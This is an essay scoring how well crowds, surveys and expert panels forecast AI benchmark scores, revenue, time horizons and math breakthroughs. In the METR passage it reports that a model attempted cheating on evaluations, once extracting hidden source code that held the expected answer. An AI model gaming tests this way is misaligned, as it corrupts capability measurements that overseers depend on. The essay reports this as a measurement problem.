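Test scores, chip prices and numbers of papers come in different units, so their signed errors can't be meaningfully averaged. Outcome percentiles, which show where each result fell in the forecast distribution, can be compared across questions. If forecasters' probabilities are sound, the results should spread evenly over the percentiles, with about a tenth below the 10th, half below the 50th and a tenth above the 90th. If most results fall above the 50th percentile, the forecasts were usually too low. If too many fall at both ends, the forecasters were overconfident but not biased in either direction.

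On some measures, a lower score is better. Perplexity, for example, measures how badly a language model predicts the next word of a text. Suppose forecasters expect a perplexity of about 20 and the best model gets 15, which is at the 10th percentile of their distribution. The model did better than expected, but the low percentile could be mistaken for disappointing progress. An analyst has to change the 10 to a 90 before combining this question with ones where higher scores are better.

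The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a common check on whether percentiles are evenly spread. It measures the largest gap, across all percentiles, between the share of results at or below a percentile and the share expected there. If 65% of results fall at or below the 50th percentile, the gap there is 15 points. With 69 questions, the largest gap must exceed about 16 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the test can easily miss a moderate bias. The test also assumes that the questions are independent, which is often untrue of AI questions.

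### Sixty-nine tournament questions

Open Philanthropy's published analysis of 111 questions used this method. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) covers forecasts that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019, on questions due to resolve between six months and more than six years ahead. Hypermind ran the same questions, but Prieto looked only at the 69 that had resolved on Metaculus.

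For each question, he took the "Metaculus prediction" at the moment forecasting closed. This combined forecast gives more weight to people with good records, then pushes the result further from the middle. He reversed the scale for questions where a lower number meant faster progress. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gave no evidence of bias across all 69 questions, but the result changed when he split the questions into four types.

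| Type of question | Example | Amount of progress forecasters expected |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Best score on a machine-learning test | Too little |
| Computing power | Total power of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers | Too much |
| Publications | Number of new papers in a branch of machine learning | Too much |
| Economic indicators | Stock-market value of certain technology companies | Slightly too much, but consistent with no bias |

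To test the contrast, Prieto first calculated a 95% confidence interval for the average percentile of each type. The interval for benchmarks did not overlap those for computing power and publications, and it overlapped the one for economic indicators by only two percentage points. He then ran a regression with benchmarks as the baseline. The other three types all had lower percentiles, and each difference was significant at the 1% level.

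A pooled test could miss this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that forecasters' average percentile is 65 on 20 benchmark questions and 42.5 on 40 other questions. The overall average is exactly 50. With 40 benchmark questions and 20 others, it would be 57.5, even though the forecasters' habits were the same. A finding of "no bias" on a mixed set of questions therefore depends partly on how many of each kind were chosen.

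The split is also evidence that the forecasters weren't generally pessimistic about AI. A crowd that expected the whole field to stagnate should have underestimated the number of papers and the amount of computing power as well as the scores. Prieto suggests that AI may be improving surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while attention and practical effects lag behind.

### How much the split can bear

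He was not fully convinced by that reading, because he doubted that some of the other questions were very relevant to AI. The supercomputers on the TOP500 list mostly run numerical simulations, and some of the most powerful don't have the graphics chips that AI developers use. The number of new papers over six months may depend more on conference dates than on growth in research. Most of the forecasts also came due before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. He added that nobody else had thoroughly checked his results.

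The biggest misses on questions about computing power came from a jump in the price of graphics chips, probably because the pandemic had disrupted supply and cryptocurrency miners were buying more of them. A price shock like this could cause errors in the same direction on several questions at once, so these misses give us little reason to think that the forecasters held a mistaken belief about chips.

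Benchmark questions can also depend on each other, so the confidence intervals are probably too narrow. When a Metaculus researcher asked how much of the contrast might be due to chance, Prieto said he was about 80% confident that the crowd really had underestimated benchmark progress up to then. He did not expect the error to last, because he thought forecasters had already started to learn from it. Metaculus's July 2022 forecasts for MATH and MMLU were close, which fits that expectation.

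Prieto examined the ten worst misses in the tournament, which concerned computing power, economic indicators, and text and image benchmarks. He found no obvious common cause. Unlike the MATH result of June 2022, none looked like a case in which a paper had come out the day before the deadline and far surpassed the record.

### Overconfidence in both directions

When the tournament's forecasters expected too much, they were often badly wrong. A result below their median was more likely to fall under the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. If their probabilities had been well calibrated, results would have been four times as likely to fall between the 10th and 50th percentiles as under the 10th. The pooled test could also miss this error. If 20% of all results fell under the 10th percentile instead of 10%, the gap would be only 10 percentage points, and a gap of 16 is needed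 to detect it.

The tournament forecasts were also only modestly accurate overall. Metaculus used a logarithmic score that gave zero to a forecast spreading probability evenly over the whole permitted range. The tournament forecasts averaged 0.701, and about 70% of them scored above zero. The average for all resolved numerical questions on the site was 2.17. Prieto concluded that the crowd had narrowly beaten chance.

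That is a little harsh. A Metaculus researcher pointed out that even someone who knows the exact odds for the sum of two dice will beat an even spread on only two rolls in three, because the rarer totals are less likely than an even spread implies. The comparison with 2.17 is also not quite fair, because many of the tournament questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual for Metaculus.

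Accuracy did not improve with the number of forecasters per question, which ranged from 25 to 100. We would expect this if the forecasters' errors were strongly correlated. Forecasts were also no less accurate on questions that closed about two years before resolution than on those that closed less than a year before.

### Why earlier and parallel reviews disagreed

Four records of AI questions on Metaculus contain quite different mixtures.

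| Record | Yes-or-no questions | Questions about a number or date | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of July 2021 | 41 | 23 | Weak signs of expecting too much progress |
| Metaculus, 2023 | 64 | 88 | Not measured |
| Prieto, 2023 | 0 | 69 | None overall, too low on benchmarks |
| Small tournament of 2019–2020 | 23 | 11 | None |

The 2021 reviewer recorded the crowd's forecast a quarter of the way through each question's life, before the answer could become obvious. The signs of excessive optimism came mainly from the 41 yes-or-no questions, most of which asked whether some development would happen by a certain date. The crowd's probabilities added up to 17.5 expected developments, but only 11 happened. If the forecasts were sound and the questions independent, the chance of 11 or fewer would be about 2.5%. Using the lower-quartile probabilities, which reflect more sceptical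 forecasters, raises that chance to 25%. The reviewer also warned that AI developments tend to arrive together, which makes a low total less surprising than either calculation implies.

Apart from their format, these questions differ from benchmark forecasts because half of them ran for less than about 77 days and because a development can fail to happen for reasons unrelated to what AI can do. On some questions, nobody seemed to have attempted the task. On another, researchers had met the technical standard but had not submitted the work to a journal, which the rules required. A forecaster can therefore overestimate how many announcements will come in the next three months and still underestimate the best test score two years later.

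The 16 numerical questions in the same review showed no lean in either direction. Eight resolved on the side of faster progress or less safety, which the reviewer counted together, and eight on the other side. But only two results fell in the middle half of the crowd's distribution, where about eight should have. If the questions were independent, well-calibrated forecasts would put two or fewer results there in about one of every 480 such sets. The two results that did fall there were both numbers of papers, which people can forecast fairly well by extending a trend.

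The remaining seven questions asked when something would happen, and six of the seven events came earlier than the crowd expected. This is mostly an effect of when the reviewer looked, so it is not strong evidence of underestimation. A date question resolves when the event happens, so the count included early events but left out those that were running late. The reviewer therefore went back to all 41 date questions, including those still open. The crowd had given five of the events at least a 75% chance of happening by then, but only two had happened, or perhaps three, because one question was in dispute. The same caution applies to the forecasts of Olympiad gold, which people could score as misses as soon as the gold came early.

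In 2023, Metaculus staff responded to a claim that the site's AI forecasts were near chance by measuring the forecasts' accuracy, not the direction of their errors. On the 64 yes-or-no questions, the ordinary crowd forecast had a Brier score of 0.207 and the weighted Metaculus prediction had 0.182. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. In a simulation, even a perfectly calibrated crowd scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time, because many of the questions were hard to predict.

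For the 88 numerical questions, the Metaculus staff used the continuous ranked probability score, which averages the Brier scores a forecast would get for predicting, at every possible threshold, whether the result will be below that number. The ordinary crowd forecast scored 0.096, the weighted one 0.103 and an even spread 0.172, where lower is better. The weighted forecast did slightly worse than the ordinary one, although it had done better on the yes-or-no questions. In a comment, one of the researchers explained that the crowd was already overconfident on the AI questions it got most wrong, and that pushing its forecast further from the middle made this worse under a logarithmic score.

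The crowd's forecasts can be useful by these measures and still be biased in one direction on benchmarks. The 152 questions covered funding, laws, export bans, company strategies, the popularity of research fields and the abilities of AI systems. Metaculus warned that a good record across all of these doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular kind of AI question.

The small tournament ran in late 2019 and early 2020 on a separate part of the site, with a mixture of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts. Prieto scored it for comparison and found no bias on either the yes-or-no or the numerical questions. The forecasters averaged 1.766 on the numerical questions, far above the 0.701 average in the later tournament. There was faint evidence that their probabilities on the yes-or-no questions were too close to 50%. The higher numerical score may not be due to the experts, because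 the two tournaments asked different questions. The 11 numerical results are also too few to split by type, so we can't tell from them whether the group underestimated benchmarks and overestimated something else.

### A million forecasts

In October 2026, Justin Dickerson, Michael Gilead and colleagues at Tel Aviv University published a far larger study in *PNAS*. It covers 1,014,122 forecasts from Metaculus and three prediction markets (Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold), in twelve subject areas over ten years. According to the abstract, quoted in Tabarrok's *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026), the forecasts were highly calibrated, meaning that events given a 30% probability, for example, happened about 30% of the time. The preprint, *The knowability of the future*, adds that this was true even early on, when little information was available.

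According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), the researchers found that the platforms consistently gave too much probability to events in technology, military conflict and international relations, and too little to events related to elections. The article covers technology as a whole and gives no separate result for AI.

This result agrees with the yes-or-no questions in the 2021 review, where the crowd also expected more developments than occurred, but it appears to contradict the finding that forecasters expected too little of AI. It has very little bearing on benchmarks. Even if the million forecasts included one for each of the 152 AI questions that Metaculus scored in 2023, those would make up only about one in 6,700. A "yes" on a technology question also doesn't always mean faster progress, and nobody has reported reversing the scale here as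 Prieto did.

Good calibration is also a lower standard than it seems. Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, imagines a market that gives every sports team a 50% chance in every match. If draws are impossible, half of all teams win, so the market is perfectly calibrated but provides no information about who will win. A market that gave one team a 100% chance in each match and was wrong in 1% of matches would be slightly less well calibrated but far more useful. Evenly spread percentiles have the same weakness. A forecaster who knew only how much benchmark scores usually rise in a year, and gave that same distribution for every benchmark, could pass a uniformity test without knowing anything about any particular benchmark.

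### What happens to the three communities

With dozens of questions, analysts can look for a consistent error instead of explaining a single surprise. Only a set that mixes benchmarks with papers, chips and share prices could have shown that the crowd's low forecasts were confined to one type of question. The four benchmarks in the Hypermind contest gave only a hint of this, when forecasters overestimated the result on image robustness. A long record also gives a single miss less weight, since the MATH miss would count as just one high percentile among many. However, percentiles don't show the size of a miss. A result just above a narrow distribution and one 40 points above the forecast can both fall at the 99th percentile.

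The larger problem with using Metaculus to compare superforecasters, rationalist-linked forecasters and ML experts is that it combines everyone's predictions into one forecast. Suppose the three groups are the same size and everyone within a group predicts the same score: 20% for superforecasters, 30% for rationalist-linked forecasters and 55% for ML experts. The median is 30%. If the result is 50%, the combined forecast is 20 points too low, although the ML experts were 5 points too high. The record would be the same if all three groups had predicted 30%.

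Different people also answer different questions, so the crowd that forecast the number of papers may have included fewer ML researchers than the crowd that forecast test scores. That could explain part of the contrast between benchmarks and other questions. The small tournament of 2019–2020 came closest to providing a record for named communities, but Prieto again received only a single set of combined forecasts. The lack of bias in those forecasts could mean that the top forecasters and the AI safety experts were both unbiased, or that they erred in opposite directions.

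## Panels and surveys scored in 2025 and 2026

Metaculus merges everyone into one forecast, but the organisers of several surveys scored in 2025 and 2026 recorded who was answering. The early pattern recurred only in part. On one large panel, experts, superforecasters and the public again underestimated AI in mathematics and programming. People who already believed that AI would advance very fast made forecasts for the 2025 benchmarks that were nearly exact on two, too low on two and too high on one. Even they underestimated how much AI companies would earn and how soon AI would solve famous open problems.

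### Forecasters who expected rapid progress

In late 2024 the AI Digest, a website and newsletter about AI, invited people to forecast what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. Epoch AI reports that 421 people took part, mostly after seeing the survey in the newsletter or on X. Almost three quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. These views are common among people who work on AI safety, so the group probably resembles the rationalist-linked forecasters more than it resembles ML researchers in general.

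| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Seven open-ended ML engineering problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.03 |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems with checkable answers | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 repairs to real Python software | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 |
| OSWorld | 361 simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 |
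| Cybench | Tasks from professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | −20.0 |

RE-Bench has its own scale, where 0 is the performance of the starting code given to the model and 1 is that of a strong human solution. On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the AI Digest group's average signed error was −6.6 points, or −2.1 without Cybench. The Hypermind crowd's average in June 2022 was −11.6. The AI Digest group's forecasts therefore leaned slightly low, mostly because of Cybench.

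Some of these results are less firm than they look. The RE-Bench score comes from a Google model that attempted only five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks newer models from Anthropic or OpenAI might have done better. The OSWorld score was first published as 66.3% and later corrected to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast error. The Cybench result is 32 out of 39 tasks, so the 20-point miss is about eight tasks.

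The FrontierMath forecast was also near-perfect partly because of timing. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score from 2% to 24%. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 275 of the 413 people on the leaderboard made their forecasts after the announcement. Those 275 could start from 24%, just as anyone who forecast MATH in July 2022 could start from Minerva's score.

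Much the same models competed on all five tests, yet the forecasts erred in different directions. If AI had simply improved faster in 2025 than anyone could have expected, the SWE-bench forecast should also have been too low. So either each benchmark had its own surprise, or the respondents made different mistakes about each one.

They made a much larger error on revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. The organisers had given them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on an OpenAI number from August 2024. The true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure, and the same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, so the old number accounts for perhaps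 40% of the error.

Respondents overestimated public concern about technology, though not everything connected with its spread. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

They also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the dangers its models pose. They gave a 60% chance to a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. If the three decisions were independent, these forecasts imply a 12% chance of all three increases, so the result was moderately surprising, mostly because of the weapons rating.

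Epoch AI compares the weapons miss with a 2025 study in which superforecasters and biology experts forecast when AI would match virologists on a troubleshooting test. Both groups drastically underestimated how much AI could help, so they erred in the same direction on a subject outside mathematics and programming. The biologists were experts on the test's subject, but not necessarily on AI.

The survey also allows a rough check on whether beliefs about the pace of AI progress affected accuracy. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to forecast higher scores than those who expected them later. The two groups were about equally accurate, and those with later dates did slightly better, by a margin that could easily be chance. If a belief in slow progress had been the main cause of error, those respondents should have done clearly worse. However, one year of related benchmarks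 is too little to rule out an effect.

### Cotra and the authors of *AI 2027*

Ajeya Cotra, whose earlier estimates of AI progress were cited by several teams in the 2022 tournament, came third in the AI Digest survey. She scored her own answers on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, and found that her forecasts were too high on nearly every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, which she had forecast about a week before OpenAI announced o3. She predicted revenue of $17 billion, which was almost as far below the result as the median respondent's forecast. She remarked that people are usually told they make the opposite mistakes, underestimating benchmarks and overestimating practical value.

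In January 2026 Cotra published new forecasts, including one for the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR gives models software tasks and measures or estimates how long each would take a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. The best model then had a horizon of just under five hours. She expected 24 hours by the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours.

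Her forecast looked too low within two months. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4.6, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Going from just under five hours to 24 takes 2.3 doublings, and 1.3 of them had already happened with this model. The 12-hour estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. But the model solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours. Cotra, who by then worked at METR, now guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

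She had been too optimistic about most scores for 2025. A few weeks after saying so, she thought she had been too pessimistic about 2026. A fixed belief about how fast AI improves would not easily explain both errors. Her January forecast stayed close to the long-run trend, adjusted slightly upward in case the recent acceleration was real, but the acceleration continued.

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might advance to superintelligence. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, compare its numbers with events and express the result as a pace, where 1 means that progress matched the scenario. They put the overall pace at about 0.65 in February 2026, which means that a year of progress in the scenario takes about 18 months. In an update, they write that data up to July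 suggest a pace of about 0.75, or about 16 months.

The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo group related predictions before averaging, which gives between 0.58 and 0.66. Weighting every prediction equally gives a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84, though they consider this a worse measure.

The individual results differ a good deal:

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened | Direction |
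|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Too high |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Two published curves | 0.66 or 1.04 times the pace | Too high or about right |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly too low |
| Leading company's value | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion by October 2025 | Too high |

AI systems started at 72% on SWE-bench and made less than a fifth of the gain that the scenario predicted by mid-2025. Progress on time horizons was slower than the curve in the original graph, but that curve contained an error. Progress was slightly faster than a central run of the model behind the curve.

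A pace below 1 doesn't necessarily mean the forecasters' median was too fast. Their scenario follows the course of events they thought most likely, which can be much faster than the median when there are many ways for things to take longer. Suppose someone thinks 2027 is the most likely single year for a development but gives most of the probability to later years. If it happens in 2029, their scenario was too fast, but their median may have been right.

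These records also overlap. Lifland co-wrote *AI 2027*, graded it and decided how the AI Digest questions resolved, so he kept his own place on the AI Digest leaderboard anonymous. Three of his colleagues came 10th, 16th and 41st. The colleague in 10th place did worst on SWE-bench Verified and the other two did worst on RE-Bench. All three had predicted too much progress on those questions. The overestimates on SWE-bench by the survey, by Cotra and by *AI 2027* are therefore not three independent errors.

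### One panel for experts, superforecasters and the public

The Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to ask different groups the same questions about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, including highly cited ML scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. Most are not ML experts in the narrow sense, but the computer scientists' forecasts seldom differed significantly from the other experts' forecasts. The superforecasters earned that title in the IARPA tournament or on a public forecasting site run by Good Judgment. LEAP is a much better basis for comparing the groups than the 2022 tournament, where nine or fewer AI experts answered some questions.

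It is still a survey, not a contest in which people spend weeks on each problem. In the first three rounds, the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on five or six questions, the median expert 44 minutes and the median member of the public 29 minutes. The clock stopped whenever they left the page, so these times leave out any research they did elsewhere.

The first round included FrontierMath, which makes it possible to compare the panel with two other groups on the same outcome.

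| Group | Date of forecast | Forecast for end of 2025 (result 40.7%) | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Metaculus crowd | Early in the question's life | 65.7% | +25.0 |
| AI Digest respondents | Winter 2024–25 | 40% | −0.7 |
| Panel experts | Summer 2025 | 31% | −9.7 |
| Panel public | Summer 2025 | 27% | −13.7 |

Superforecasters' answers were similar to the experts'. The high forecast comes from an early snapshot of Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024), when only 15 people had answered. The crowd's last estimate was 42.4%, but people could revise their forecasts until the deadline, so that figure is a poor measure of foresight.

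The panel forecast about six months later than the AI Digest group but was further from the result. One reason may be that it was given a lower starting score. Murphy and colleagues told participants that the best score was 19%, based on Epoch AI's own tests, whereas most of the AI Digest respondents could have seen OpenAI's 24% for o3. The panel experts expected a gain of 12 points in about half a year, while the AI Digest group expected 16 points beyond o3's score in a full year. By that comparison, the panel was not especially pessimistic about the speed of improvement. Its forecast was too low because the score rose by almost 22 points from the panel's baseline.

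The 2025 result was just inside a typical expert's middle range of 23.3% to 41.3% (the 25th to 75th percentile), so the miss was not a great surprise to the experts either. The public's range ended at 35%.

The errors are much larger for later dates. The median expert predicted 55% by the end of 2027 and 75% by the end of 2030, and the public predicted 38% and 50% for the same dates. The best score had already reached 94% by September 2026, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Benjamin Todd was one of the panellists and is a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the effective altruist movement.

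The final scores must therefore lie between 94% and 100%, which makes the experts' 2027 forecast 39 to 45 points too low and the public's 56 to 62 points too low. For 2030, the experts' forecast is 19 to 25 points too low and the public's is 44 to 50 points too low. A typical expert had given a 25% chance that the 2030 score would be above 93%, and the score passed that level more than four years early.

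These bounds assume that a score on the current test counts. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a revised benchmark with 295 problems at the levels the panel forecast. The revision can't account for a 39-point gap unless it altered a large share of the problems. AI systems have also done as well on harder material. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on Tier 4, a separate set of exceptionally difficult problems.

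### Hard programming problems and long tasks

The panel's forecasts were also too low on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of problems from programming contests. When the benchmark came out in 2025, *LiveCodeBench Pro* reported that the best models solved none of its hard problems without outside tools. In November and December 2025, the median expert on the panel forecast that the best score on the hard problems would be 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The 2026 forecast was therefore at least 19 points too low, and a model reached the 2030 forecast about five years early.

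The superforecasters' and the public's forecasts also seem to have been too low. Todd predicted 23% for the end of 2026 and says this was well above the average in all three groups. However, a quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030, so the group's longer-term forecasts varied widely.

The jump to 33% is smaller than it sounds because the set contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, as a reader of the institute's post pointed out. Before that, four models had solved one problem each, covering three different problems in total. If we treat the problems as a random sample, five out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 58%. The institute nonetheless says the question will resolve at 33% or higher. Todd gives a higher score of 53% by the end of 2025, or eight of the 15 problems. On either figure, the forecast of 14% was too low under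 the question's rules, even if it was not so far from the models' real ability when people made it.

In April and May 2026 the panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds four times out of five. This horizon is shorter than those for lower success rates, and the best model's was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April.

| Group | 80% horizon at end of 2026 | Median year for eight-hour tasks |
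|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. With more than seven months to go, this was already above the public's median forecast, though 18 minutes below the experts' and 24 minutes below the superforecasters'.

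The recent trend makes those two forecasts look too low. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says METR's original graph showed the length of tasks doubling every four months. If the 80% horizon kept doubling at that rate after May, it would reach eight hours around October 2026 and about 12 hours by the end of the year. Every group's median forecast for eight-hour tasks, including the superforecasters' 2028, would then be too late.

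But METR may not be able to measure the horizon precisely. METR (2026) found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating, which the model attempted more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. The estimated horizon can change depending on whether METR counts such an attempt as a success, counts it as a failure or excludes it. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also conclude that the models are getting harder to measure. The answer to the end-of-2026 question could therefore depend on METR's choice of tasks and scoring rules as well as on what models can do.

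### Famous open problems in mathematics

Forecasters' errors, measured in years, were largest on when AI would solve problems that mathematicians had not. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve a problem such as one of the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. Todd gives their median estimate as about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven Millennium problems in 2000 as the most important unsolved questions in mathematics, and by 2025 people had solved only one.

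The LEAP experts were less pessimistic, perhaps partly because their question also covered AI that substantially helped people reach a solution. In 2025 they gave a 10% chance that this would happen by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. If their probability rose evenly through the 2030s, their median date would be about 2037. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

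According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the problems in September 2026. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and formal validation of the solution could take several years. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. If the September date stands, the error is −28 years for the surveyed researchers and about −11 years for the panel.

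This error looks worse when measured in years than in probability. Experts who gave a 10% chance by 2027 had not treated the event as impossible, and the median of 2054 doesn't show how likely the surveyed researchers thought the event was in the next two years. The agreement among all the groups on the panel is more telling. ML researchers, superforecasters, the public and at least one effective altruist with a record of high forecasts all expected the event much later than September 2026, and they agreed like this on few other questions.

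In January, only eight months before the Millennium problem result, Cotra, one of the most accurate forecasters in the AI Digest survey, still expected the gap between contest problems and research to last the year. She was about 80% confident that AI would solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad, which it did. But she also named five tasks that AI would probably not manage by the end of the year, including writing, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. A solution to a Millennium problem is easily good enough, and it fits her description if proving a well-known conjecture counts as starting from scratch.

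Todd had made a similar assumption. He says he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and producing new insights.

### Settled, overtaken and open

Several of these questions have deadlines in the future, so their results have different standing.

In the table, "overtaken" means that a result has already passed the forecast before the deadline.

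| Forecast | Predicted | Latest result | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | Experts 31%, public 27% | 40.7% | Settled, too low |
| FrontierMath, end of 2027 | Experts 55%, public 38% | 94% | Overtaken |
| FrontierMath, end of 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% | Overtaken |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard), 2026 | Experts 14% | At least 33% | Overtaken |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard), end of 2030 | Experts 33% | At least 33% | Reached early, may still prove too low |
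| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Public 3 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes in May | Overtaken |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 | 3 hours 6 minutes in May | Open |
| OpenAI and Anthropic revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion in July | Overtaken, but revenue can fall |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, end of 2026 | Cotra 169 | At least 166 | Open |

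The last row covers an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that two newer models now lead the index. Cotra's forecast for the index may turn out to be close.

Counting the questions where results have already passed the forecast would exaggerate how often forecasters were too low, because any overestimates for 2027 or 2030 can't be confirmed yet. The settled questions are a fairer sample, and they include the overestimates on SWE-bench Verified and public concern. This bias matters for Todd's conclusion that almost everyone underestimated progress, because several of his examples have deadlines still to come. It matters less for FrontierMath, where the 2027 forecasts are already certain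 to be too low.

Todd also says that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that experts did better, and that the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The public's medians were the lowest on FrontierMath and time horizons, as his ranking suggests. But the panel's figures don't clearly support him about superforecasters, who matched the experts on FrontierMath and were slightly higher on time horizons. Superforecasters expected self-driving taxis to provide 8% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, compared with the experts' 20%, but that question has not been resolved.

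In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters' forecasts were clearly lower than experts' on all three language-model benchmarks. The difference has since narrowed, and on some questions it has reversed. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a summary in which superforecasters were the group that expected AI to improve fastest at forecasting. Their median date for AI to beat superforecasters on the ForecastBench benchmark was 2028. Good Judgment objects that the full report differs greatly from the summary. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that the best systems had probably matched superforecasters. This question is also open, because the institute has to extrapolate from superforecasters' predictions last collected in 2024, and because the forecast was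 for AI to beat superforecasters, not match them.

Superforecasters have revised their broader views more than experts have. In 2025 and 2026, the panel rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap.

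The clearest difference in the direction of errors is now between people who expected very rapid progress and the general panel, not between superforecasters and experts. The first group's forecasts were too high on SWE-bench Verified, and *AI 2027* predicted progress that was too fast overall. The panel's forecasts were too low on FrontierMath and hard programming problems. But the two groups rarely forecast the same thing for the same date. They did for FrontierMath at the end of 2025, when the AI Digest group was almost exactly right, the panel was about 10 points too low and the small Metaculus crowd was 25 points too high.

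Both sides have underestimated AI revenue. *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd may be an exception, since he forecast $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 and now thinks this could be too high.

None of these tests measures judgement well. METR's November update included a task in which models designed new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Forecasters who predicted low scores because they doubted that AI could do work that requires judgement were wrong about the scores, but their doubts may have been more accurate than their forecasts. The panel made its large errors on problems whose answers a program can check,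 which are also the easiest problems for developers to train models on by rewarding correct answers.

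## What forecasters' written reasons reveal

Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster who also works on the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, gave AI a 2% chance of helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. This low forecast reflects the prize's rules more than doubt about AI. He explains in the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts a solution only after it has been in print for two years, so a proof had to be published by the end of 2025 to count. He gave 40% for 2030, about twice the panel's median, and 80% for 2040.

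Under the same rule, a solution from September 2026 can't count before September 2028, so the expert panel's implied median of about 2037 is at most nine years late, not eleven. The panel's 10% probability for 2027, which seemed far too low, will probably turn out to be a good forecast.

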